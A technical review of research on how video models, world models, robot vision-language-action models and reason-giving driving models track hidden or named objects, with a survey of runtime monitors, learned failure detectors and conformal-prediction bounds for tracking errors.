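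GPT-6.1's low score on *TOC-Bench* shows that a model can succeed at the shell game but do poorly at tracking other things that happen to an object in a video. To count how many times an object disappears over half a minute, a model must keep a history of events as well as the object's final position.

### What world models keep of a hidden object

A world model predicts how a video will continue, and a robot can use such predictions to plan. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (September 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried to train one to predict videos in which hidden objects continue to exist. They wrote 150 programs, each of which generates many versions of one event with different colours, lighting and speeds. In 90 of them, an object passes behind something, enters a container or disappears behind a moving screen. In the other 60, solid objects block, support or hit one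 another. They trained Cosmos3-Nano, an existing video model, on 1.5 million clips to produce the second half of each clip from the first.

Twenty people then compared its output with that of 13 other video models, without knowing which model had made which clip. The trained model came third overall and first among the four that continue a clip from its last frame. Its rating was 222 points above the next best of those four, which corresponds to winning about 78% of comparisons between the two. In one example, a ball was under one of three cups on a turntable. After half a turn, the trained model's clip showed the correct cup being lifted, while a commercial model's clip showed the wrong cup being lifted, the one now standing where the ball had been. The trained model ranked first at restoring a still scene after a screen had covered it, but eighth at collisions.

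The study doesn't establish that this skill carries over to new kinds of scene, because the test clips came from the same 150 programs as the training clips. Zhang and colleagues left the original Cosmos3-Nano out of the comparison, so the gain from training is unknown. The raters also judged natural motion and fit to the written description, so the ranking doesn't reflect permanence alone.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined a world model's internal representations rather than the images it generates. The model, V-JEPA 2, has an encoder, which represents the visible parts of a video, and a predictor, which fills in the representation of hidden parts. They made pairs of synthetic clips that differed only inside a hidden strip, where a moving ball either continued or vanished, and checked which clip the prediction resembled more. In one version of the model,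 the prediction was closer to the clip with the ball in 92% of scenes at first, but in none 0.27 seconds later. By comparison, a pedestrian walking behind a van could be out of view for two seconds.

The result depends partly on how much of the surrounding picture is visible. When the researchers also masked most of it, as in the model's original training, that version kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. They suggest that the predictor normally fills a gap using what surrounds it at that moment rather than what was there before.

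For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over a ball, the encoder's output still held enough information for a simple classifier to identify the contents with 91% to 100% accuracy. The same kind of classifier found the ball in only 2% of scenes when applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed.

Brief training on synthetic boxes raised the share of scenes in which the model predicted the ball from at most 17% to 100%. With backgrounds from real video, which it had not trained on, the share was 85% to 97%. But even when the end of a clip showed that the ball had gone, the trained model's predictions still favoured the ball's presence in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. In a tracker, this would be like no longer deleting tracks too early but keeping ghost tracks of objects that have gone.

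Xie and Alanwar also trained a model on videos of real hands closing over a digitally added coin. The model could distinguish a hand holding the coin from one that had held it earlier and from one that never had. It succeeded on eight unseen clips and largely succeeded on four more from two people absent from training, but only partly succeeded on a separate set of magic-trick videos. This is better evidence that a model carries information over from earlier frames than Zhang and colleagues provide, though it comes from very few clips.

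Their work is also a reason to distrust rising benchmark scores. The training with boxes raised one version's score on IntPhys, a test of intuitive physics, from 84% to 93%. Training without boxes raised it to 94% but did not teach the model to expect a ball inside a box.

### Too few frames

Extra frames rarely help, which suggests that sparse sampling isn't the main cause of these failures. Luo and colleagues varied the number of frames from 3 to 16 and found no consistent improvement. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, the smaller of their two main open models, with larger frames and 16 frames a second instead of 8. Its score on the real cup games fell from 34% to 27%. On *TOC-Bench*, using 96 frames instead of 32 changed both models' scores by less than half a point.

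GPT-6.1 solved the cup games from video sampled at no more than 8 frames a second, the rate the open models received, so those frames contained enough information. The sampling rate can still matter for other videos, because the frames don't show an event that happens entirely between two of them.

### Losing the object between frames

Another possible cause is weak binding, meaning that the model fails to attach a feature, such as "the one with the ball", to a particular object. Yang and colleagues separated this from failing to follow the object afterwards. A separate tracker, SAM2.1, followed every cup or card and drew a number on it. They then changed what Qwen3-VL-8B had to do:

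| Task for the model | Synthetic cups | Synthetic cards | Real cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the plain video | 28% | 28% | 34% |
| Answer from the video with numbers drawn on it | 44% | 40% | 33% |
| Name the number of the target at the end | 28% | 36% | 38% |
| Name the number while the evidence is fresh, then answer from the tracker's record | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| The same, but with the video shown again before answering | 38% | 72% | 47% |

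In the synthetic games, the model could always identify the right cup just after the ball went under it, or the right card while it was face up. But it failed when it had to keep track of that cup or card through the shuffle, even when every object was numbered. Real games were harder. Of the 52 remaining errors there, 38 came from choosing the wrong cup at the start or from the tracker losing one of the other cups, which threw off the left-to-right count.

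In the last row of the table, the model had the correct facts in writing but often gave a different answer when it received the video again, so adding a tracker to such a model may not fix its errors. A stronger model may not need a tracker. GPT-6.1's score on the real games fell from 92.5% to 71% with the external tracker, mostly because of errors in the tracks, but its score on *TOC-Bench* rose from 52.5% to 57.7% when it was given a written timeline of when each object was visible.

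### Answers drawn from language habits

A model may also base its answer on what usually follows such a question in text. To test this, Luo and colleagues replaced every picture with a blank white image and asked 62 models the same questions. The models answered "same" about 72% to 86% of the time, depending on what they had answered with the real pictures. With the real videos in which the quantity stayed the same, they correctly answered "same" only about 60% of the time. The real pictures therefore made the models less likely to answer "same" but did not reliably lead them to the right answer.

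One open model was more confident when it wrongly answered "same" than when it correctly reported a change. It also gave more weight to the first frame when it made this error. This is consistent with a failure to update an initial impression, but it is a correlation in a single model.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) compares answers on original videos with answers on occluded versions, which add the option "cannot determine from the video". On one set of questions, people scored 95% on the originals and 92% on the occluded versions. On a measure combining the two, people scored 97% and no model scored above 35%.

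Patterns learned from text can't explain the shell-game failures, because the wording of the question gives no clue to where the ball is. They may influence which wrong cup a model chooses. They are more likely to affect answers to conservation questions, since many texts describe water keeping its volume when poured.

### What a score in text says about a machine that acts

A low score shows that a model could not report an object's position or history when asked in that way. A robot built on the model might still act correctly, because its movement output could draw on visual information missing from the model's text answers, much as V-JEPA 2's encoder kept information that its predictor barely used. Many household tasks also involve objects that look different from one another, so a robot can find them again by appearance without having tracked them.

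A high score is also limited evidence that a model would work in a moving machine. The model answers once, after the clip has ended, so its score doesn't drop if it loses track of the ball halfway through and then recovers. A robot that reached for the cup before the model recovered would take the wrong one. An answer of "left", "middle" or "right" is also much less precise than the position a gripper needs. Speed doesn't affect the score either. Yang and colleagues' system with the smaller model took an average of 110 seconds to answer a question about a 12-second cup game, which is far too long for a moving machine.

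A developer without access to GPT-6.1's weights can't train it further to output movements. For robots built on open models, those models' near-chance scores are therefore a better guide than GPT-6.1's. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the failures they found impair planning, tool use or object handling.

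## Experiments in which robots and cars act on the wrong object

A robot can grasp, carry and place an object correctly and still have moved the wrong one. This mistake often begins with a reference error, in which the system links a word, label or memory to the wrong thing.

### From a phrase to a grasp

Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch the bowl on the cabinet, and there is a second bowl on the stove. The robot has to pick out the right bowl and keep it as the target while the scene changes, finding it again if the bowl or the camera moves. Finally, it has to grasp the bowl and check that it has the right one.

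An error in the first step is the hardest to catch because every later step can still succeed. A robot that mistakenly selects the stove bowl at the start may track it perfectly and grasp it cleanly. If the robot then compares the bowl in its gripper with the one it selected, the two will match.

If the robot later loses track of the bowl it chose, it has to search again, and the original instruction may no longer identify the right one. Once the robot has lifted the bowl and dropped it on the counter, "the bowl on the cabinet" no longer describes any bowl. If a person then puts the second bowl on the cabinet, the phrase describes the wrong one. A failed search can send the arm to a neighbouring object or to empty air, and a clumsy grasp can move the bowl, so that the robot has to search again. If the robot's final check fails to detect that the bowl is not in place, the robot goes on to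 the next task, such as pouring soup, as if it were.

If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, and no step corrects an earlier error, the whole sequence succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

One solution is for the robot to identify which object the phrase refers to once, at the start, and then track that object. This works for "the bowl on the cabinet" but not for "clear everything off the cabinet", which the robot has to reinterpret each time it looks.

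### Memorised movements

Developers often test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects in very slightly different starting positions. They built a harder version that changes the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks or the surroundings, and tested three well-known models on it: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5.

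One task is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm still picked up the salad dressing. The researchers give these as examples and do not report how often each happened.

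Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO almost always failed when the objects' positions or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with new positions. Small shifts were enough to cause failure. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once an object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place, and π0.5's dropped to zero beyond about 0.4.

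If a bottle is moved and the arm reaches for its old spot, the model has memorised a movement, but it may still have interpreted "salad dressing" correctly. Changing the task is a better test of whether the model matches words to the right object, because the arm may have to go to a different object in a familiar scene. But a success score only records a failure, whether the arm went to the wrong object or fumbled the right one.

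Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, made that separation by recording which object the arm went for. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a video will continue.

| Setting and model | Went for the object now named | Went for the original object |
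|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The arms usually completed the task with the old object, so they moved correctly but acted on the wrong thing. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the new instruction had reached the network, since a simple classifier could identify the newly named object from the network's internal values. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the training data. When the same scene nearly always comes with the same task, a model can learn to select the task from the image, so training does little to make it use the instruction.

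Their results also qualify the finding about nonsense instructions. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 65% on the LIBERO tasks that vary the object, and from 98% to 12% on those that vary the goal, where the scene probably offers fewer clues about the task. The words clearly influence the robot's movement, but they can disrupt it much more easily than they can direct it to a different target.

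Other tests suggest that this bias isn't built into the design. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), a real robot running π0.5 had cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta in front of it. When asked for the Fanta, it went for the right can in nine of ten trials and took the Coke in the other. *InstructMove* (2026) also found that π0.5 could locate a different object when given a valid new description. But when the instruction named something that wasn't there, the arm reached for some object in 99 of 100 scenes and lifted one in 66. A model that outputs only movements can't report that an object is missing, but it could keep the arm still.

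### A bowl, another bowl and a ramekin

Newer systems do much better on LIBERO-PRO. In World Action Agent, a general-purpose vision-language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, operates a simulated arm through a set of tools and can preview each planned movement before making it. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 75.6%, compared with 12.8% for π0.5 and zero for OpenVLA. The system draws on a library of procedures and reference images it built from demonstrations of other tasks. Its best score also relies on exact three-dimensional data from the simulator, and the score fell to 71.1% with simulated depth cameras.

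One of its failures closely follows the steps above. The instruction named the patterned bowl that started on the cabinet, which was in view at turn 1. The agent then lost track of it. By turn 22 it was approaching the bowl on the stove, and at turn 41 it was trying to grasp a ramekin, a small baking dish. Each episode in the main tests allowed 50 turns, so even if the agent had noticed its mistake then, it would have had little time to correct it.

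The agent went from the right bowl to another bowl, and then to something roughly bowl-shaped, which suggests that it kept the general idea of the task but lost track of which object it involved. Its object-finding tool may have contributed, because it searches the latest image for a phrase, and a search for a bowl can return any bowl. The agent is also instructed to prefer the current image when that conflicts with an earlier judgment. This helps it determine where a bowl is now, but the current image can't show which of two bowls started on the cabinet. Zhang, Huang and colleagues didn't test whether either feature caused the failure.

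The researchers picked out this failure and two others from an evaluation of 200 episodes. They don't say how many episodes failed, but their published success rates for the same types of tasks average about 85%, which would mean roughly 30 failures. The case therefore shows that a capable agent can drift from one object to another, but not how often that happens.

The other two failures happened in later steps. In one, the agent judged that its fingers were on either side of a pudding box when they were both to one side of it, so they closed on nothing. In the other, it released a bowl near the edge of a plate but kept describing the bowl as centred, so the final check missed the error.

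### Remembering what a cup hides

*ActMem* (2026) gives a simple example of why robots need memory. A cup covering a block looks the same as an empty cup in the current image, but the robot may have to treat the two differently. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models*, tested this with a simulated task called Cover Blocks, in which identical cups cover three coloured blocks and the robot then has to lift the cups in a given order, based on the colours of the blocks underneath.

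The researchers trained four versions of the same world-action model, each with a different memory setup. The first had no memory. The second received the opening image and up to seven recent ones, taken a second apart. The third received all the images so far, also taken a second apart. The fourth compressed those images into a store of fixed size and, for each patch of the current image, retrieved the robot's earlier observations that looked similar or were in the same place.

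| Memory | Successes in Cover Blocks (of 50) | Successes in five other memory tasks (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 11 |
| Opening image and recent images | 39 | 16 |
| Every image so far | 35 | 15 |
| Compressed store | 49 | 15 |

A robot that lifted three cups in random order would get the order right one time in six, or about 8 times in 50, so the model without memory did little better than guessing. The model with the compressed store almost solved the task. The model that received every image did slightly worse than the one that received only a few, so more history did not always help.

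Almost all the benefit came from this one task. On the other five, which include swapping blocks and repeating a demonstrated order, no version succeeded more than 16 times in 250. Memory helped when the robot could already do the movements and lacked only one fact about the past.

Cover Blocks also requires a fairly easy kind of memory. If the cups stay where they are, the robot can remember that red was on the left without following any particular cup. Zhang, Wen and colleagues say that large changes of viewpoint remain difficult for their system, because it stores positions in the image rather than in the room. It also records only one image a second, so it could miss a quick swap. A real shell game requires something closer to true tracking, and *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports that a physical robot with memory succeeded at one 75% of the time.

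A robot can also lose sight of an object when it turns its camera away. According to *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026), many robot models are built on the implicit assumption that the object named in the instruction is in view when they choose a movement. The paper's system scans the surroundings when it can't find the object and keeps a lasting record of where things are.

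### When to leave an object alone

A robot can also use memory to detect when it has too little information to act. The system in *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) fetches an object described by its relation to a container, such as a block inside a box. It keeps a probability for each possibility: that the target is a particular object inside the container, a particular object outside it, present but not yet found, or absent.

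Each new view updates the probabilities. In one simulated episode, the probability that the target was a certain object inside the container was 0.29 from the first view, 0.80 after the camera moved to the right, and above 0.99 after a closer view from above. The robot grasped the object only after that last view. Its rule allows a grasp only when every other possibility is below about 6%. The robot can also take the cover off the container or defer, ending the attempt without grasping anything.

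The researchers ran 25 simulated episodes, five in each of five situations. They compared the full system with versions that lacked one part, and with four existing methods they adapted to the same robot. IntroPlan was the best of those four.

| Version | In plain view | Partly hidden | Under a cover | Ambiguous | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
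| No memory across views | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| No option to defer | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| IntroPlan, adapted | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Removing memory across views cut success with partly hidden objects from three in five episodes to none. But the version without memory did better in two other situations and succeeded in only one fewer episode overall. Each version ran only five episodes per situation, so differences of one or two mean little. The option to defer mattered most when the target was absent, which is true almost by definition, because deferring was then the only correct response. Koh and colleagues had also used the same simulated scenes during development, which could have inflated their system's results.

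The system ran on a physical robot for five trials in each of six conditions. It succeeded in every trial when the target was in plain view, when it had to change its viewpoint, when a cover hid the target, and when the target was absent. It also recovered all five times after the software falsely reported that a grasp had failed. When the software instead reported that a camera movement had failed, the system failed all five trials because it deferred even though the target was there.

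Five trials are too few to establish a success rate. A robot that succeeds only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in every 20 experiments, and one that succeeds 45% of the time would get none out of five just as often. The result of zero out of five is a little more informative than the perfect scores, because the robot gave up in all five trials. That points to a fixed cause, possibly the rule that the robot may not use the same viewpoint twice in one episode. Giving up is a safer error than grasping the wrong object. The trials were also slow, averaging between 134 and 209 seconds depending on the condition.

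### Driving models that give reasons

Some driving models write a short reason before they output a path, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". This seems to provide a readable record of which object the car is responding to, which end-to-end networks otherwise lack. The record is useful only if the reason describes the scene correctly and the path follows from it.

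Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, and 43 of those made claims about the scene that the images didn't support. One reason was to keep distance from the lead vehicle "directly ahead in our lane", but that vehicle was in the next lane. This is the same kind of reference error as the robot's. Confusing the lanes could make a car brake unnecessarily for a vehicle in the next lane or fail to slow down for one in its own.

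Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues judged 7 of these 26 paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched the manoeuvre. They chose the scenes for variety, so these proportions don't describe ordinary driving. One person did most of the labelling.

Judging whether a path matches the stated reason is hard when the road curves. In the case of the trash bin, the car nudged left, as the reason described, moving from 0.96 metres right of its lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the road curved right, the path still ended 6.6 metres to the right of the direction the car had first been facing, which could be mistaken for a move to the right within the lane.

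This complicates a more pessimistic result from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026). In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, they took cases where the reason a model gave mentioned going left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. They then edited the reasons and measured how far the path shifted. The table gives their results for three models on one set of real recordings. The two columns for edited reasons leave out the shift that a harmless rewording causes.

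| Model | Stated side matched the path | Average shift, reason deleted | Average shift, decision rewritten | Average shift, cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | Under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

On a second dataset, the side AutoVLA stated matched the side where its path ended in 187 of 202 cases, while both Alpamayo models did no better than chance. But the test didn't allow for the shape of the road, so a bend could cancel out a small nudge. Actual agreement is probably higher than 46% for Alpamayo 1.5, though Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that it is well short of complete.

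The columns on edited reasons show whether the reason affects the path. AutoVLA's reasons nearly always matched its paths, yet deleting the reason changed the path more than rewriting the decision did. Its path seems to depend more on whether some text is present than on the content of that text. With Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision changed the path more than deleting the reason did, but moved it only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

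*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a driving simulator. The reasons that a model called ORION gave agreed closely with its driving. When the researchers inserted a reason it had given when braking, the model planned to travel less far in 82% of steps. It did the same in 81% of steps when they shuffled the words of that reason into nonsense, and in 90% when they inserted only the word "depicts", repeated. The agreement between ORION's words and its driving therefore doesn't mean that the words were guiding the driving.

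Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its own reasons less often in this simulator, but the meaning of those reasons still affected it. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting a reason about a car ahead on an empty road, the car travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. The simulated images differ from the real ones Alpamayo was trained on, which may have made it rely more on the words, so the researchers treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. Each inserted reason shortened the planned distance over the next two seconds by only about 0.4 metres, but these small effects can add up if the same mistake persists from one plan to the next.

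Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object that a model had named as its reason. The object no longer appeared in the new reasons, which is encouraging, but the paths didn't always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 gave a stopped truck as its reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, it gave a different vehicle as its reason for nudging left, but the path stayed about the same.

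In *Lost in Fog* (2026), disturbing the cameras shifted Alpamayo-R1's path by an average of 21.8 metres when the model's stated reason changed and by 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. A changed reason is therefore a useful warning sign. The result is weak evidence that the reason determines the path, because a disturbance bad enough to change the reason would probably also change the path directly. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the reason and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the reason.

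A model that drives better doesn't necessarily give better reasons for its driving either. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models on 200 samples before and after further training. The paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse. So if a model gives "slow down for the pedestrian" as its reason, an engineer can't assume that the car has kept track of the pedestrian, or that it would have driven differently if she hadn't been there.

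### Comparing the remedies

The most direct way to keep a robot from drifting from one object to another is to give each object a lasting label. *OA-WAM* (2026) uses labels that stay fixed for the whole episode, even if an object's position or appearance changes. The robot follows the label, and the system also predicts how each object will move, which let it detect most of the track swaps the researchers deliberately introduced. *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA* (2026) describes similar records for a walking robot, one for each role in the task, such as the target and the destination. The system updates these records as the robot moves and uses them to check the result.

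A label would probably have helped the agent that drifted to the ramekin, but it would not correct a wrong choice at the start. *OA-WAM* acknowledges that a label attached to the wrong object in the first image can produce a track that looks perfectly consistent. The models that kept targeting the original object when the instruction named another would have needed a different remedy, such as training in scenes where only the instruction determines the task.

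Explicit memory can store facts that a label leaves out, such as which block is under which cup, but someone has to decide what to store, and stored facts can go out of date. If a person moves the cup while the robot is facing the other way, the robot will act on the old position as if it were current.

Checking an object's identity again just before contact catches some of these errors before they cause harm. The system in *Learning to Compose* (2026) identifies and records the objects the instruction refers to before anything moves. Before a grasp, it looks for a candidate that overlaps the recorded object or lies within 3 centimetres of it. It then shows a vision-language model the original and the candidate and asks whether they are the same physical object, skipping this step if it has already confirmed the object and the object hasn't changed since. The system tells the model that a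 similar appearance isn't proof and lets it answer yes, no or unsure. It asks the model again once the object is in the gripper.

This check would very likely have rejected the ramekin. It might not have rejected the stove bowl if the two bowls looked alike, because only an unbroken track can tell identical objects apart, and vision-language models have a mixed record at maintaining one. The check also compares the candidate with the robot's first choice, so, like a label, it can't catch a mistake in that choice. Checking against the original instruction as well would catch it, provided the instruction still describes the scene.

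Asking the user is the only one of the four remedies that brings in new information about what the person meant, so it suits a phrase that fits two bowls equally well. These experiments barely tested it, because although IntroPlan can ask for clarification, Koh and colleagues counted each request as a decision to defer, so nobody answered. A household robot can usually wait for a reply, but a car in moving traffic usually can't. The robot also has to recognise that it needs to ask. When the object in the instruction was missing, which was a good reason to stop and ask, π0.5 reached for something else 99 times out of 100.

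## Methods that limit tracking errors while the system runs

A car or robot has no ground truth to compare its tracks with while it is running, so it can't measure its own errors directly. Engineers can look for indirect signs that a track is wrong, leave safety margins large enough that an error does no harm, or add a second source of information. They also have to decide what the machine should do when it loses track of an object.

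### Rules about how real objects behave

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a system while it runs and can trigger a safe response. The simplest monitors look for behavior that real objects don't show, such as flickering, jumping or vanishing in plain view. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote rules of this kind, each in under 60 lines of code. One rule flags an object that appears, disappears and reappears within a set time, and another flags three vehicle bounding boxes that overlap heavily.

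They ran these rules on night-time video from a street camera and checked 50 alarms from each rule by hand. The detector had made a real error in 96% of the flicker alarms and all of the overlap alarms. It had been highly confident in some of these errors, so a monitor that looked for low confidence would have missed them. These figures don't show how many errors the rules missed. For example, if the detector picks up a pedestrian for several seconds and then loses her for good, the flicker rule raises no alarm, because it only flags objects that disappear and then reappear.

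Temporal logic is a formal language for writing statements about order and timing that software can check. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) uses it to write two rules for camera tracking. The first rule requires that any object detected with over 80% confidence, away from the edges of the image, was also in the previous frame with over 70% confidence. The second requires an object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%.

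The overlap rule catches some identity switches. A pedestrian's box might be 0.6 metres wide and move at 1.4 metres per second. At ten frames a second, it shifts 0.14 metres between frames and overlaps its previous position by 77%. If her track jumps to someone a metre away, the overlap drops to zero and the rule flags it. But if the two people are only 0.4 metres apart, the overlap is still 33% and the rule misses the switch. The rule is therefore weakest in crowds, where switches are most likely.

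The first rule would raise a false alarm when the woman steps out from behind the van, because she appears in the middle of the image. To prevent this, the monitor would need a record of which areas are hidden. The rule also starts from objects in the current frame, so it can't flag one that has just vanished. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran both rules in the CARLA simulator and found that each took less than a millisecond with ten objects in view. They measured only computing time, not how many errors the rules caught.

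Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extended this kind of logic to cover spatial relations. One of their rules requires every three-dimensional box to contain at least one lidar point. Another gives the system one second to assign a class to a new object, and the class must then stay the same until the object disappears. They checked recordings rather than a moving car, and found labelling errors in public driving datasets.

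In the Tempe crash, the software was still changing the pedestrian's class 4.2 seconds before impact, 1.4 seconds after it first detected her. The class rule could therefore have raised an alarm about two seconds before the car needed to start braking. However, the rule depends on correct track identities. If Uber's software gave her a new identity each time it changed her class, the one-second allowance would have restarted with each change.

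A rule can also compensate for missed detections. In *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, a confirmed track is kept after a missed detection if its last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. The system allows this for at most two misses in a row, to avoid keeping tracks without evidence. At ten frames a second, the rule covers gaps of up to 0.2 seconds, but not an object hidden behind a van for two seconds.

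All these rules need boxes, labels or identities as input. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead applies temporal logic to the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent an image. This removes the software that turns images into labels and can itself fail, but the resulting rules are probably harder for engineers to read.

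### Learned failure detectors

Some errors break no obvious rule, so researchers also train networks to recognise them. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that summarises a lidar detector's internal values over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. The monitor uses this summary to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car.

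The detector missed a person or object in 15% of the nuScenes test frames. When Yatbaz and colleagues set their monitor to catch 95% of those frames, it also flagged 76% of the frames without a miss. At that setting, about 18% of its alarms would be correct, little better than the 15% expected from picking frames at random. At a setting that caught half the frames with a miss, about 27% of alarms would be correct. The monitor did slightly better when it used earlier frames than when it used a single frame. Flagging frames by the detector's own confidence did worse than chance, probably because crowded frames contain both more misses and more confident detections. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supporting signal that takes little compute, not as a safety guarantee.

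In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to judge from a few images whether a robot had followed its instructions. They focused on mistakes in which the robot does something sensible but wrong, such as reference errors. To create examples of these mistakes, they paired recordings of successful runs with instructions for a similar task, such as lifting the blue block instead of the red one.

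I-FailSense was right about 91% of the time in simulation and 74% of the time on recordings of real robots. The published scores imply that on the real recordings it caught 109 of 138 mismatches and wrongly rejected 42 of 138 correct runs. A general-purpose model with no special training was right slightly more often, at 75%. The mismatches came from swapped instructions, so the test doesn't show how well I-FailSense would recognise a robot that drifts from one bowl to another halfway through. I-FailSense also judges a sequence of images of the movement, so it may find an error only after the robot has moved the wrong object.

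Other detectors monitor the robot during the movement. At each step, they convert the internal values of the robot's network into a risk score and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets that threshold using successful runs, which limits how often the alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failures go undetected.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFECAST* that such detectors become unreliable when the clutter, lighting or instruction wording differs from the runs used to set the threshold. They added altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. On a physical robot running π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm that flagged every run would have scored 0.73, because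 most runs failed. The scores of 0.41 and 0.54 are averages over nine alarm settings, so a well-chosen setting might do better. With a related model, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run.

Yu and colleagues built a monitor for driving models that give reasons. It compares the stated reason with the planned path. Among the cases with reliable reasons, it flagged all seven unsafe paths that didn't match their reasons. This kind of check can't catch the two unsafe paths that did match, or detect a pedestrian that neither the reason nor the path accounts for.

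### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a system's past errors to bound its next one. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used it to steer a simulated car around pedestrians at a junction.

Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded predictions of where a pedestrian would be one second later, and sorts their errors from smallest to largest. The 95th smallest error serves as a 95% bound. If the next error arises in the same way as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th is at least 95%. In general, with *n* recorded errors and an allowed failure rate δ, the bound is the *p*th smallest error, where

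*p* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the bound is 0.8 metres, the planner allows for the pedestrian being anywhere within 0.8 metres of her predicted position. The method works with any predictor and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, which is its main attraction.

A bound that may fail in 5% of frames is weak for a system running at ten frames a second, because it can fail once every two seconds on average. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one during a two-second encounter would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real failures cluster, so they would affect fewer encounters but last longer in each, which gives the planner less chance to recover.

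Lindemann and colleagues deal with this by dividing the allowed failure rate among the frames. To keep the total at 5% over 20 frames, the bound for each frame may fail only 0.25% of the time. A finite bound then requires at least 399 recorded errors, and with exactly 399 it equals the largest of them. Keeping the total at 5% over an hour of driving would take about 720,000 recorded errors for each frame.

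Calibrating on whole tracks is usually less wasteful. The engineer takes the worst error from each of 99 recorded tracks and uses the 95th smallest as the bound, so the 5% chance of exceeding it applies to a whole track instead of a single frame. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) follow this approach for falling and colliding objects, after adjusting for differences in how hard the predictions are, and count a missing prediction as an infinite error. Under that rule, if a tracker lost five of the 99 pedestrians, the 95th smallest error would be infinite, and the engineer would have no finite bound to give the planner.

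Without such a rule, a bound can look good while ignoring lost tracks. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) put conformal margins around detected boxes in three driving datasets, and made the margins tighter overall by widening them only for difficult detections. The margins help a planner judge how far away a detected cyclist is, but they can't cover a cyclist the detector has missed. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the system has each person's correct past positions, an assumption that an identity switch would violate.

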